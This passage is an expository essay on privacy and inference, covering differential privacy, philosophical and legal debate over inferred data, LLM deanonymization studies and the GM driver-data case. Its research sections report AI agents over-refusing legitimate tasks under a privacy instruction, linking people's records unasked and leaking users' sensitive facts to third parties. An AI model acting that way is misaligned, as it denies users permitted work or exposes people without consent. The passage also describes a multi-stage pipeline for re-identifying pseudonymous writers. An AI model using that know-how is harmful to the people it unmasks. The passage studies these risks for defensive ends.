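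Contact lists can also expose relationships between non-members. In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) found that a model could often predict correctly whether two non-members in a member's address book knew each other. All these studies measure what a network could do with its data. Garcia cautioned that his results do not show that any platform builds profiles of its members' friends who have not joined.

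### What differential privacy protects

Statistical agencies face a version of this problem whenever they publish census or health survey results. They want the public to learn about the population without learning about any one respondent. Computer scientists have made this aim precise with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an organisation publishes.

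Let D be a dataset that contains Ines's record, and D′ the same dataset without it. Let M be a procedure that computes a result from a dataset and adds some random noise. M is differentially private if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one person's record (taken in either order) and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, any result is almost as likely without Ines's record as with it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two likelihoods can differ. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including her record can make a result at most about a tenth more likely. δ (delta) is a tiny extra probability that makes the condition easier to satisfy in practice.

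Suppose a survey includes 20,000 people with the stomach disease, and 12,000 of them buy antacids weekly. Ines's record can change that count by at most one. With ε at 0.1, an agency would typically add or subtract about 10 at random, and might publish 12,007. Nobody can tell from this whether she is one of the 12,000, but the supermarket can still divide 12,007 by 20,000 to get the figure it needs for its model, about 60%.

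The same limit applies to what happens to her as a result of the publication. If the survey had a 10% chance of leading an insurer to raise her premium even without her record, including her record could increase that chance to at most about 11% (with δ at zero). Differential privacy limits this increase but does not reduce the original 10% chance.

Statisticians once used a stricter test, which *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) traces to Tore Dalenius in 1977. Under this test, publishing statistics discloses something about a person if it lets others determine that person's record more accurately than they could without the statistics. Even a survey that left Ines out could therefore disclose something about her. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) calls such comparisons problematic because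 general knowledge, such as the fact that smoking causes cancer, would then count as a privacy violation.

This question became a practical dispute over the 2020 US census, which the Census Bureau planned to protect with differential privacy. Kenny and colleagues tried to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. They built one predictor from the 2010 census data and two from versions of that data protected with differential privacy. All three seemed equally accurate, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Ten specialists replied in Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, that the predictors had worked as they should. To call such inferences privacy violations, they wrote, "is to define science to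 be a privacy attack". For example, if medical research shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that Mr. S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of it, but the research did not violate his privacy, since it took place before he was born.

They are right about publishing the pattern. Their claim that such a prediction "is not about the individual", since it changes if she moves house, is less convincing. Ines's health score would change if she bought different groceries, but an insurer who used it would still be making a decision about her. Publishing a pattern and applying it to a named person are separate acts, and differential privacy only deals with publication. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) proposes a form of data protection that covers applying the pattern, to give people some protection against predictions that companies make by comparing them with many others.

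### The Inference Principle

Mainz thinks that inferring an undisclosed fact about a person usually doesn't violate her right to privacy. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the Inference Principle, under which anyone who obtains information legitimately can draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. He accepts that an inference may leave a person with less privacy, but denies that it violates her right. He leaves open whether using the result would be wrong.

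He gives two main examples. In one, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends him pictures. Smith does not know that people need dialysis only if their kidneys do not work properly. Tom has read this in a textbook, so he infers that Smith has bad kidneys, which Smith would rather he didn't know.

In the other example, Jones is proud of his pickup truck and often bores his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with technical details about it. Tim trains a model on public databases and discovers that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. He uses the model to infer how Jones votes. Jones does always vote Republican and has been trying to keep this from Tim. Mainz thinks that neither Tom nor Tim violates anyone's right to privacy, since each uses only public information and what his friend or neighbour chose to tell him.

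Mainz compares his principle to Robert Nozick's theory of justice. Nozick held that if people start from a just distribution of goods and change it only by just steps, such as gifts and voluntary sales, the result is just, however unequal. Likewise, Mainz argues, if Tim obtained all his information legitimately and reasoned correctly, it is hard to see how a wrong could have occurred. Whether Jones wanted Tim to know does not settle the matter.

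The comparison assumes that drawing the inference is harmless, which Mainz's critics deny. Mainz also says that some of the objections to Nozick don't apply to information, because few people think it unjust if one person knows a lot about someone and another knows nothing. That seems right about neighbours, but a republican would object if an employer or a government knew a lot about someone, because the knowledge would give it power.

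Mainz has a further argument for the step itself. Thomson held that knowing something about a person does not in itself violate his right to privacy, though the way someone finds it out can. If Tom violated Smith's right by inferring that he had bad kidneys, Tom would have done so merely by thinking, and many philosophers doubt that a thought alone can violate a right. This is a good defence of Tom, but it is less clear that it helps a company. The supermarket has to run a program to produce Ines's health score, and it can then store and sell the score. Prohibiting these acts would not restrict what anyone thinks.

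The principle also seems to conflict with Mainz's earlier work. Tim sets out to learn how Jones votes and succeeds, against Jones's wishes. Tim therefore seems to violate Jones's right under the account of negative control that Mainz developed with Uhrenfeldt, unless Jones gave up control over information about his politics by talking about his truck. In the 2022 article, Mainz stays neutral about which account of the right is correct and notes that his principle may require changes to some of them.

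### Annabel's genome and Sherlock Holmes

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, hold that a person keeps her right to privacy over an inferred fact unless she meant to make that fact public. In their view, nobody can waive a right by accident. If a man gives his neighbour a key so she can water the garden, she may not also use the swimming pool.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To promote medical research, she posts her DNA sequence online under her own name, without realising that a specialist could diagnose the disorder from it. A researcher called Brian diagnoses it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think he violates her right to privacy, even though she published the sequence herself.

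Most people would probably agree about Brian, but he both infers the fact and publicises it, and Mainz's principle covers only the inference. Rumbold and Wilson therefore consider a second case, in which Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and he deduces her disorder from the stories she tells. They accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy if he tries to work it out, even if he never tells anyone. They admit that this conclusion is surprising and would apply to much ordinary behaviour, such as working out from remarks at a family dinner that one's sister has lost her job.

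Those who hold that inferring an undisclosed fact can violate privacy limit the claim in several ways. Someone who cannot help drawing a conclusion has no duty to avoid it, as when a friend who claims to have trained as a chef serves a bad coq au vin and the guest concludes that the claim is false. An infringement may also be justified, for example if a detective is investigating a crime. And people have to avoid an inference only if they have reason to think that the person would want to keep the fact private. If Brian worked out Annabel's eye colour, for example, she presumably wouldn't mind.

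Rumbold and Wilson apply this last condition to two projects that analysed Twitter posts. In 2014, the British and Irish charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that alerted its users when someone they followed seemed distressed or suicidal. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. Many people disagreed, and Samaritans shut the app down nine days after the launch. The other project tried to detect seasonal flu. Rumbold and Wilson think the flu project may be permissible, because people who post about their coughs are unlikely to mind, but that looking for suicidal thoughts would violate people's right to privacy.

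Mainz replies that people can waive rights unintentionally. On some theories, consent depends on what a person communicates, and she may communicate more than she intends. He adds that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online.

He also argues that the alternative is absurd. Suppose Tim knows what pickup trucks reveal about their owners, and knows he will be unable to avoid drawing the conclusion once he sees Jones's truck. Since Tim can still avoid learning about the truck, Rumbold and Wilson seem committed to saying that he should look away when Jones comes home, or put his fingers in his ears when Jones mentions it. Their view might even imply that Tim, if he were bad at reasoning, would have a duty not to take a logic course.

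This is a serious problem for a duty between neighbours, but less serious for a duty on companies, because the supermarket chooses whether to calculate a health score. It can sell Ines antacids and keep the receipt without running the model. The argument about consent is also weaker when applied to companies. Ines may know that the supermarket draws conclusions from her shopping, but she cannot know which purchases it will combine or what it will infer from them, so it is hard to say that she communicated consent to any particular conclusion.

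The philosopher Renée Jorgensen addresses this difficulty in the case of police forces that use statistics to predict who will break the law. She argues that citizens should be able to anticipate which variables the authorities will use as predictors, so that they can avoid them. If the same standard applied to shops, the supermarket could draw inferences from Ines's shopping as long as she could find out beforehand which purchases counted. That would give her back some of the ability to plan that the German court thought unlimited data processing took away. But someone who needs antacids can't easily stop buying them, and a published list of predictors would be very long.

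### Inference and the X-ray device

Most people think that looking into a man's locked safe with an X-ray device violates his right to privacy. Munch, another participant in the dispute about wiretaps, argues that if someone could learn the same thing just as reliably by statistical inference, the two acts need not differ morally.

The obvious difference between inferring a fact and seeing it is the kind of evidence. *Don't Look* (Munch, 2021) points out that a statistical inference usually supports only a credence, or degree of confidence, whereas seeing something can justify simply believing it. The supermarket can be 89% confident that Ines is ill, but it may not know that she is. If privacy is lost only when someone else knows a fact, as some versions of the access account imply, she would have lost none.

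Munch asks why violations of privacy are wrong, and whether the reasons still apply when the intruder becomes confident of a fact without knowing it. He argues that the most influential accounts extend to some statistical inferences, sometimes with further assumptions. If the reason is that others may use the information to harm the person it concerns, confidence is often enough. An employer who wants to avoid hiring pregnant women will reject an applicant who is 89% likely to be pregnant, just as he would if he had seen her positive test. The same applies if the reason is that people need some control over how they present themselves, because a colleague who is nearly certain of a woman's secret will also treat her differently.

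It is harder to say whether a wrong inference violates privacy. Munch asks whether a gay man loses privacy if others learn that, on the evidence, he is very probably not gay. One might say no, because they have been misled, or yes, because they have learned something true about the probabilities. Mainz avoids this question by considering only correct inferences. A customer whom a supermarket wrongly marks as ill may have lost no privacy about her health, since there was no illness to discover, but she can still lose a job offer because of the mistake.

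Mainz says that a full answer to Munch is beyond the scope of his article, but he briefly replies that people object to the X-ray and not to the inference because Tim obtained his information legitimately, while the person with the X-ray device looked into somebody else's safe. This explains the intuition only to someone who already accepts that how a person learns a fact matters more than what they end up knowing. Munch argues that the interests at stake depend largely on what the person ends up knowing.

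Munch also rejects Thomson's view that merely knowing something can never violate a right, and suggests that privacy rights might affect what people ought to believe. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, similarly treats privacy violations as states of knowledge or belief that are wrong because they rest on illicit reasons, much as discrimination does. Both are minority positions, but a critic of commercial profiling doesn't need them, because running a model on someone's shopping data is an action, not just a state of knowledge.

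### When the inputs come from hidden tracking

Even if the Inference Principle is correct, it applies only to information that someone obtained legitimately. Two Android apps sent BidMachine their users' precise location without telling them. A broker that used such coordinates to infer that a user was ill could not appeal to the principle.

Mainz concedes that companies obtain much of the personal information behind real inferences illegitimately, and is willing to grant that the inferences are then illegitimate too. Strictly, his principle does not settle whether an inference from stolen data is a further violation. But it does imply that if someone obtained an inferred fact illegitimately, at least one of the inputs must have been obtained illegitimately.

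He makes a similar concession about social networks. He does not think that Facebook violates a non-member's right merely by inferring her politics from her friends' politics, since people make such guesses about one another all the time. But Facebook may know who her friends are only because they let it copy their contact lists without her consent. If she has a complaint, he says, it is about how Facebook got those lists.

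These concessions leave much of the trade outside the principle's protection. A broker's file may combine public records, shop purchases and data from ad auctions, and the principle does not apply to a conclusion that relies on even one illegitimate input. Even if Ines willingly handed over her card, the company may have obtained the pattern illegitimately, by learning what antacids indicate from medical data it had no right to use.

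In a footnote, Mainz considers a case in which Tom asked Smith about the dialysis because he knew what it would reveal, and also knew that Smith did not know this and would object. Mainz says that Tom might then have obtained the information illegitimately, by deceiving him. A supermarket is in a similar position if it offers a discount card in order to predict its customers' health and expects them not to realise it. The principle might still protect a shop that collected purchase data to manage its stock and only later thought of the health model, or one that told customers plainly what it would infer. Mainz and his critics may reach similar conclusions about other real companies while disagreeing about Tim.

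### The law on inferred data

Mainz concludes that if lawmakers want the law to follow morality, they should probably not extend privacy law to inferences from legitimately obtained information. European law, however, can cover such inferences, because the GDPR's definition of personal data can include a conclusion that a company has drawn about someone. The GDPR also gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which an organisation may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

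In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that the GDPR's special categories of personal data include facts that others can deduce. To prevent corruption, Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published the declarations online. A reader can usually tell from a partner's name whether the official is gay, so the court held that publishing the name counted as processing data about sexual orientation, even though a name is not sensitive in itself.

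Later rulings extended this reasoning. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that data on someone's visits to certain websites can fall into a special category whether or not what the visits reveal is correct. In 2024, it held that an online order for medicines that only pharmacies may sell counts as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else. So the inference need not be certain, but the court has not said how probable it must be. Ines bought her antacids at a supermarket, and the purchase raises the probability of one disease to 29%. If that is enough, a great many shopping records are health data. If it isn't, the stricter rules might not apply until the company also uses the data on coffee.

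In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that classifying inferences as personal data would not be enough, because people have weaker rights to see, correct and object to data a company has inferred than data they supplied. They proposed a new right that would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge the result.

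Under this right, an insurer that bought Ines's health score would have to justify using groceries to judge illness and disclose that a customer with one clue is more likely to be healthy than ill. The right would not forbid inference as such, so someone who accepts the Inference Principle could still support the right as a matter of fairness.

The EU has not enacted the right as a whole, but courts have established parts of it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, and in 2025 that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how such a decision was made. Neither ruling gives Ines a general right to demand that a company justify an inference before using it. Mühlhoff identifies another gap, which arises when a company trains a model on properly anonymised records. The GDPR does not apply to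 those records, however sensitive the model's later predictions. A narrower definition of personal data would widen this gap, and the EU's member states have agreed to resist such a change in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and state laws differ. California treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can ask to see them even if the business generated them itself. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from other data, which could include a health score based on grocery purchases. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, notes that recent federal bills also cover inferred data, but considers this insufficient because most of these laws and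 bills still rely on people to manage individual records.

If a company trains a model with differential privacy, Ines can do little to change its predictions by exercising her right to have her record deleted from the training data. Differential privacy guarantees that the model would be almost the same with or without her record, so the better it protects her as a contributor, the less difference deletion makes. To prevent the model from making predictions about her, she would have to delete the purchases to which the company applies it, or stop the company from applying it to her.

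Ogbogu therefore recommends that regulators examine what AI models can infer, and that companies audit them for the ability to infer sensitive facts from ordinary interactions. Audits could show which systems are risky, but a supermarket can predict a stomach disease from purchases of antacids and coffee using only a few percentages and its customers' receipts. A rule about what companies may do with such predictions would cover cases like this, which an audit of AI models would miss.

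## Tests of how much AI can infer and whom it can identify

A language model can guess undisclosed facts about a person from ordinary writing, such as a forum post or a question to a chatbot, without anyone first collecting shopping records or building a statistical model. If it can also search the web, it can try to identify the writer. Researchers test both abilities on texts whose authors they already know and count the correct answers.

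### How few facts single a person out

Re-identification means finding out who an unnamed record or account belongs to, and people did it long before language models existed. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known results, including Latanya Sweeney's 2000 finding that ZIP code, gender and date of birth single out 87% of the US population. Rough arithmetic shows why the share is so high. Eighty years of birth dates and two genders give 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If a ZIP code has 10,000 residents, each equally likely to have any of these combinations, a given resident has about an 84% chance of sharing theirs with nobody else.

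Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, using only a handful of films. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. The share varies between populations, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* put it at nearly 75% for the Chinese city of Shenzhen. A larger dataset offers little protection. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* put the risk at no less than 22%, compared with the 5% that a United Nations data centre treats as acceptable.

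A record can be unique and still have no name on it. To identify Ines from four places she visited, someone has to find the same places next to her name in another source. For decades, this matching required either structured data or a patient investigator.

### Guessing facts from ordinary text

Models can also guess facts about a person without identifying them. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues showed that Facebook "likes" predict private traits (cited in Huang, Fu and colleagues, *InferPriv*, 2026). In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues found that language models could often infer a person's location, occupation or income from online comments that did not state it.

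Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* that a model correctly guessed the writer's gender in 89% of cases, income in 74%, location in 59% and age in 50% for one collection of Reddit-style posts. Its average accuracy across all eight attributes was 65%. The location result is more impressive than the gender result, because a coin toss would get gender right about half the time and there are far more places to choose from. However, the collection was made for testing such guesses, and many real posts contain no clues.

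Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish such inference from aggregation, in which a model gathers facts that are already public but scattered. In their example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites sometimes ask for a pet's name to reset a password, so even this could help a thief. To identify the author of an anonymous account, a model usually needs both abilities. It infers a rough profile from the posts and then searches for someone who fits it.

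### 338 Hacker News users

Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process of identifying people from their online posts in February 2026. They selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles, but kept details such as employers and interests. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each user, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

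The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on almost all the others. Two measures describe this result. Recall is the share of findable people whom the agent names correctly, here 226 / 338 ≈ 67%. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct:

226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

An attacker who acts only on the agent's most confident answers will usually make fewer mistakes but miss more people.

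These users were easier to find than most because they had published their identities, and people who do that are probably careless about other clues too. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, and for ethical reasons they did not test the agent on Hacker News users who were trying to stay anonymous.

### When most targets cannot be found

Everyone in the test had an identity that the agent could in principle find. Suppose instead, purely as an illustration, that this is true of only one target in ten. Out of 1,000 accounts, 100 are findable, and the agent identifies 67 of them. Suppose also that it still names the wrong person for 7.4% of all targets, as it did in the test (25 of 338), which makes 74 wrong names. Precision then falls to

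67 / (67 + 74) ≈ 47.5%

So more than half of the people it names would have nothing to do with the accounts.

The 7.4% rate might not hold in practice. When a target can't be found, any name the agent gives is wrong, which could raise the rate, but a thin profile might also make the agent decline to guess more often. Lermen and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an average profile than on the test profiles.

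They examined varying match rates in a separate experiment, in which they cut Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. If π is the share of targets that have a match, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

TPR is recall, FMR is the share of matchable targets for whom the attacker picks the wrong person, and FPIR is the share of unmatchable targets for whom the attacker picks anyone. The example above uses π = 0.1, TPR = 0.67, and a value of 0.074 for both FMR and FPIR.

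In the illustration, the attacker stays equally willing to guess as matches become rarer. Lermen and colleagues instead had him guess more selectively, which kept precision at 90% but lowered recall. They report that recall never dropped below about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. An attacker can therefore keep his answers reliable if he is willing to miss most people.

The figure for one in 10,000 is somewhat doubtful, though. Under the formula, it holds only if there is no more than about one false alarm per million unmatchable targets, and the experiment included only 5,000 such targets. Even if none of them had set off a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and false alarms would then far outnumber correct matches. The figure for one in ten allows about one false alarm per thousand, and 5,000 profiles are enough to check that roughly.

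### Four stages and 89,000 accounts

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches profiles within a fixed collection. It works in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model turns each person's posts into a short profile of facts and interests.
2. Search: software converts each profile into a list of numbers, arranged so that profiles with similar content get similar numbers, and shortlists the nearest candidates.
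3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks one or abstains.
4. Calibrate: the system attaches a confidence score to each match, and the attacker decides how high a score has to be before he accepts it.

The researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Someone who knows a person's name and wants to find out what she writes under a pseudonym would face the same task. With the threshold set for 99% precision, an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1% of the people. The first two stages of the system alone found 4.4%, and the full system found 45.1%, or about 445 people, with four or five wrong matches. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage. The search often put the right account on the shortlist without ranking it first.

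The comparison slightly favors the new system, because the Netflix method was designed for film ratings and here had to work with a list of employers, cities and programming languages. In a test on film discussions, which suit the Netflix method better, that method still found nobody at 99% precision, and the new system found only 2.8% of users. The new system did much better with people who had written more. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

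### Netflix again

Ko, Jeong and colleagues made a closer comparison in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026) by returning to the Netflix data. They gave an AI agent a few of one user's ratings, with some of the stars and dates slightly altered, and asked it to find that user in a pool of 1,000.

With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time. Narayanan and Shmatikov's classical algorithm scored 56.0%, or 60.2% when it allowed for larger errors in the dates. With eight ratings, both models and the algorithm scored above 97%. Only GPT-5 clearly beat the algorithm, and only when data was scarce. But Narayanan and Shmatikov had to design their algorithm, whereas the AI agents worked from a general description of what to compare.

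Agents sometimes identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues wrote pairs of small tables, one with identifiers and one without, with exactly one person in common. They asked for a routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in up to 25%. An analyst might therefore learn someone's identity without trying to.

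### Interviews and chat logs

In 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with the names removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists interviewed and judged that it had identified nine. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if at least three of four attempts produced the same person. That left 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody has confirmed them, because the true identities are not public.

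To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li had a model write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions. The best systems named 47% to 48% of them. This is higher than the 3.4% for the real interviews partly because many of the people were journalists, film-makers and company founders with a public profile. The attempt on the real interviews also used a smaller model and a stricter rule for accepting a match. Neither percentage is an estimate for the general population, and Wen and Li warn against reading theirs as one.

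On average, the systems confidently and correctly identified 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications together often fit only one person, while many actors share the same film credits. Three models named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching, using what they had learned in training, so removing a web page now may not protect the person it describes.

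Chatbot users can hide their identity from the provider by sending questions through an intermediary that removes their names and network addresses. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether the provider could still recognise these users by comparing their new conversations with old ones from identified accounts. They used real chat logs and set the matching threshold so that the system wrongly recognised 10% of users who had no earlier conversations on file. It correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of people who used AI to write software, but for at most about 10% of general users. The test included only about 30 programmers, and they are easier to recognise because they tend to return to the same project. Someone who asks about a medicine one month and a holiday the next is probably much harder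 to recognise.

### What an assistant gives away

AI assistants also write to third parties for their users. Suppose Ines's assistant books her a hotel room and, based on her past shopping, asks for decaffeinated coffee and a bland breakfast. The hotel can guess from the request that she has a stomach disease, even though the assistant didn't mention one.

In October 2026, Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They invented ten people and gave each a memory file that an assistant could consult. They added records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble, and asked five assistants to answer routine messages about travel, meals and meetings. Another model read only the assistant's reply and had three guesses at the sensitive fact. They counted only tasks that did not require the records, and subtracted the correct guesses this model made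 when the memory file did not contain them.

When told not to overshare, three of the assistants (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) named the sensitive fact in less than 1% of cases. The other model still guessed the fact in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases. For example, asking for food with less salt suggested high blood pressure, and asking to be back before sundown on Friday suggested that the user was Jewish.

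These rates are higher than the risk from any single message because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. The guessing model was also prompted to look for secrets, unlike a hotel clerk. The problem still matters for control because Ines did not write the message and may never read it. Huang and colleagues suggest that an assistant could ask whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medicine, and get the user's approval when a request might reveal something sensitive.

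### Rewriting text to hide the writer

The simplest defence is to mask names, places and other explicit identifiers before publishing a text. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested this and several stronger methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews whose speakers an agent had already identified. Their own method uses a web-searching model to find details in each interview that could identify the speaker. It then drafts several versions with vaguer wording in those passages and chooses among them based on how much they reveal and how much useful content they keep.

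Three AI models then tried again to identify the speakers. To measure the text's usefulness, Li and colleagues counted how many pairs, each made up of a fact about the speaker and a point the speaker made, could still be recovered from it.

| Treatment | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking explicit identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| A brief request to a model to anonymise the text | 11–18 | 87.0% |
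| Adaptive rewriting by Li and colleagues | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Differential privacy works well for published statistics but badly here, because it replaces words at random until little meaning is left. The adaptive method looks like the best compromise, but it loses about a quarter of the information, and a researcher may need the unusual details it removes. It also isn't guaranteed to protect against a better model.

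Another option is to change the facts. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in their fictional interviews with plausible false ones, and average identification success fell from 75% to 34% on a sample that at least one system had previously identified. Some models noticed the contradictions, took them for transcription errors and still named the right person. False details also make a text less useful as evidence and may lead an attacker to someone else. In the main test, when models had the right name in their search results but gave another answer, 82% of those answers named a specific wrong person.

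Other methods disguise how a person writes. In *I Am No One* (2026), paraphrasing that targets an author's style cut a combined score of precision and recall for recognising authors from 66 to 26 and kept the text fluent. This helps less if an attacker relies on subject matter rather than style. Pham and colleagues found that the rewriting tools they tried made almost no difference to how many chatbot users they could recognise.

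Guesses about people's attributes are harder to prevent than identification. After Shen and colleagues rewrote their Reddit-style posts, correct guesses about location fell from 59% to 10%, but those about gender fell only from 89% to 73%, and those about income did not fall. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, point out that a model can still make a usable guess from very little information when an attribute has only a few possible values. They add a string of characters to the text that makes a model refuse to answer. With their full method, accuracy on open-source models fell from about 50% to below 5%. But finding the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, and an attacker who noticed it could presumably delete it.

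Another defense is to instruct the model to protect privacy instead of changing the text. In experiments by Ko and colleagues, a privacy instruction almost stopped GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 from linking records, even when the user named a target. GPT-5 still completed nearly as many legitimate tasks as before, but Claude's completion rate fell from 99% to 45% because it refused too many of them. Such an instruction is useful for a company that wants to keep its analysts from identifying customers by accident, but it does not stop an attacker who writes his own instructions.

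### What a lower price changes

None of these experiments involved a real attacker. They measure what models can do with the data researchers gave them, and a company that could identify who wrote anonymous posts may not want to. Lermen and colleagues do not claim that their agent is better than a skilled investigator. It uses clues that a person would also recognise, but it works in minutes where a person might need hours.

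The difference in cost matters because expense used to protect most people. At $1 to $4 each, running the agent on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If an investigator spent three hours on each account and charged $50 an hour (invented figures), the same job would cost $1.5 million. Only a government or a very determined company would spend that much, and it would concentrate on a few important targets. At the lower price, an employer could check the pseudonymous posts of every applicant. Many of the matches might be wrong, which would matter little to an advertiser but a great deal to an applicant mistaken for somebody else.

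The price of identifying a pseudonymous writer matters to the argument from domination because it affects how many people have power over her. Someone who criticises her employer online under another name depends on him not finding out, and her anonymity is less secure if he can identify her for a few dollars.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals by AI companies to help would work, because the researchers' own system consists of summaries, searches and rankings that each look harmless. Two of the five best systems in Wen and Li's test were also open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run without a provider's safeguards.

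Writers can reveal less from now on if they accept saying less, but they cannot easily take back what they posted when identifying them took a lot of work. As Wen and Li note, the legal scholar Paul Ohm warned in 2009 that data which seems anonymous on release may become identifiable as other information accumulates. Such data may also become identifiable as the tools for searching that information improve.

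## Cases in which profiles were used to decide about people

Identifying someone or guessing a fact about her changes little in her life until somebody acts on the information. Courts and regulators can prove that somebody did, because they can demand contracts and internal records that outside researchers never see. Their cases don't show how often this happens, since most begin with a suspicion of wrongdoing, and harmless or helpful uses rarely reach a court. Some of the documents are also weaker evidence than others, since a complaint contains one side's allegations and companies often settle without admitting them.

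### General Motors and the price of braking hard

From 2016 to 2024, General Motors (GM) used OnStar, the connection service built into its cars, to collect data on how its customers drove. A feature called Smart Driver, which GM advertised as a way for people to improve their driving, logged hard braking, rapid acceleration, late-night driving and speeds above 80 miles per hour. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that GM had also recorded some drivers' precise location every three seconds.

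GM sold the data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint*, the brokers gave each customer a driving score based on risk factors that GM had developed, and GM's contracts required them to sell insurers access. Insurers then used the scores to raise premiums, cancel policies or refuse cover. The states that sued GM put the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. GM made about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), which works out to no more than about $2 per driver.

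Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports that one woman's car insurance premium rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. Other factors can also raise premiums, so the data may not have caused the whole increase.

GM told the brokers that its customers had consented. Most of them signed up at a dealership while buying a car, where they faced 29 pages of terms and an 18-page privacy statement. Nebraska alleges that neither document disclosed the sales. Customers who clicked "I decline" got a warning that safety features such as automatic crash response would stop working. Dealership staff could earn bonuses for enrolling people and allegedly enrolled some without asking.

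*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports the states' allegation that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers it was not monitoring them. GM later removed these customers from the programme without telling them, and allegedly left their existing data with the brokers and insurers. In California, customers could opt out of data sales, but this had no effect on GM's sales to these two brokers. When the state's privacy regulator asked GM in 2023 who it disclosed driving data to, GM did not mention either broker.

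Drivers can request their reports from LexisNexis and Verisk, as the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office points out. But drivers first have to know the reports exist. According to The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info*, many learned of the tracking only when their insurer cancelled their policy or charged them more.

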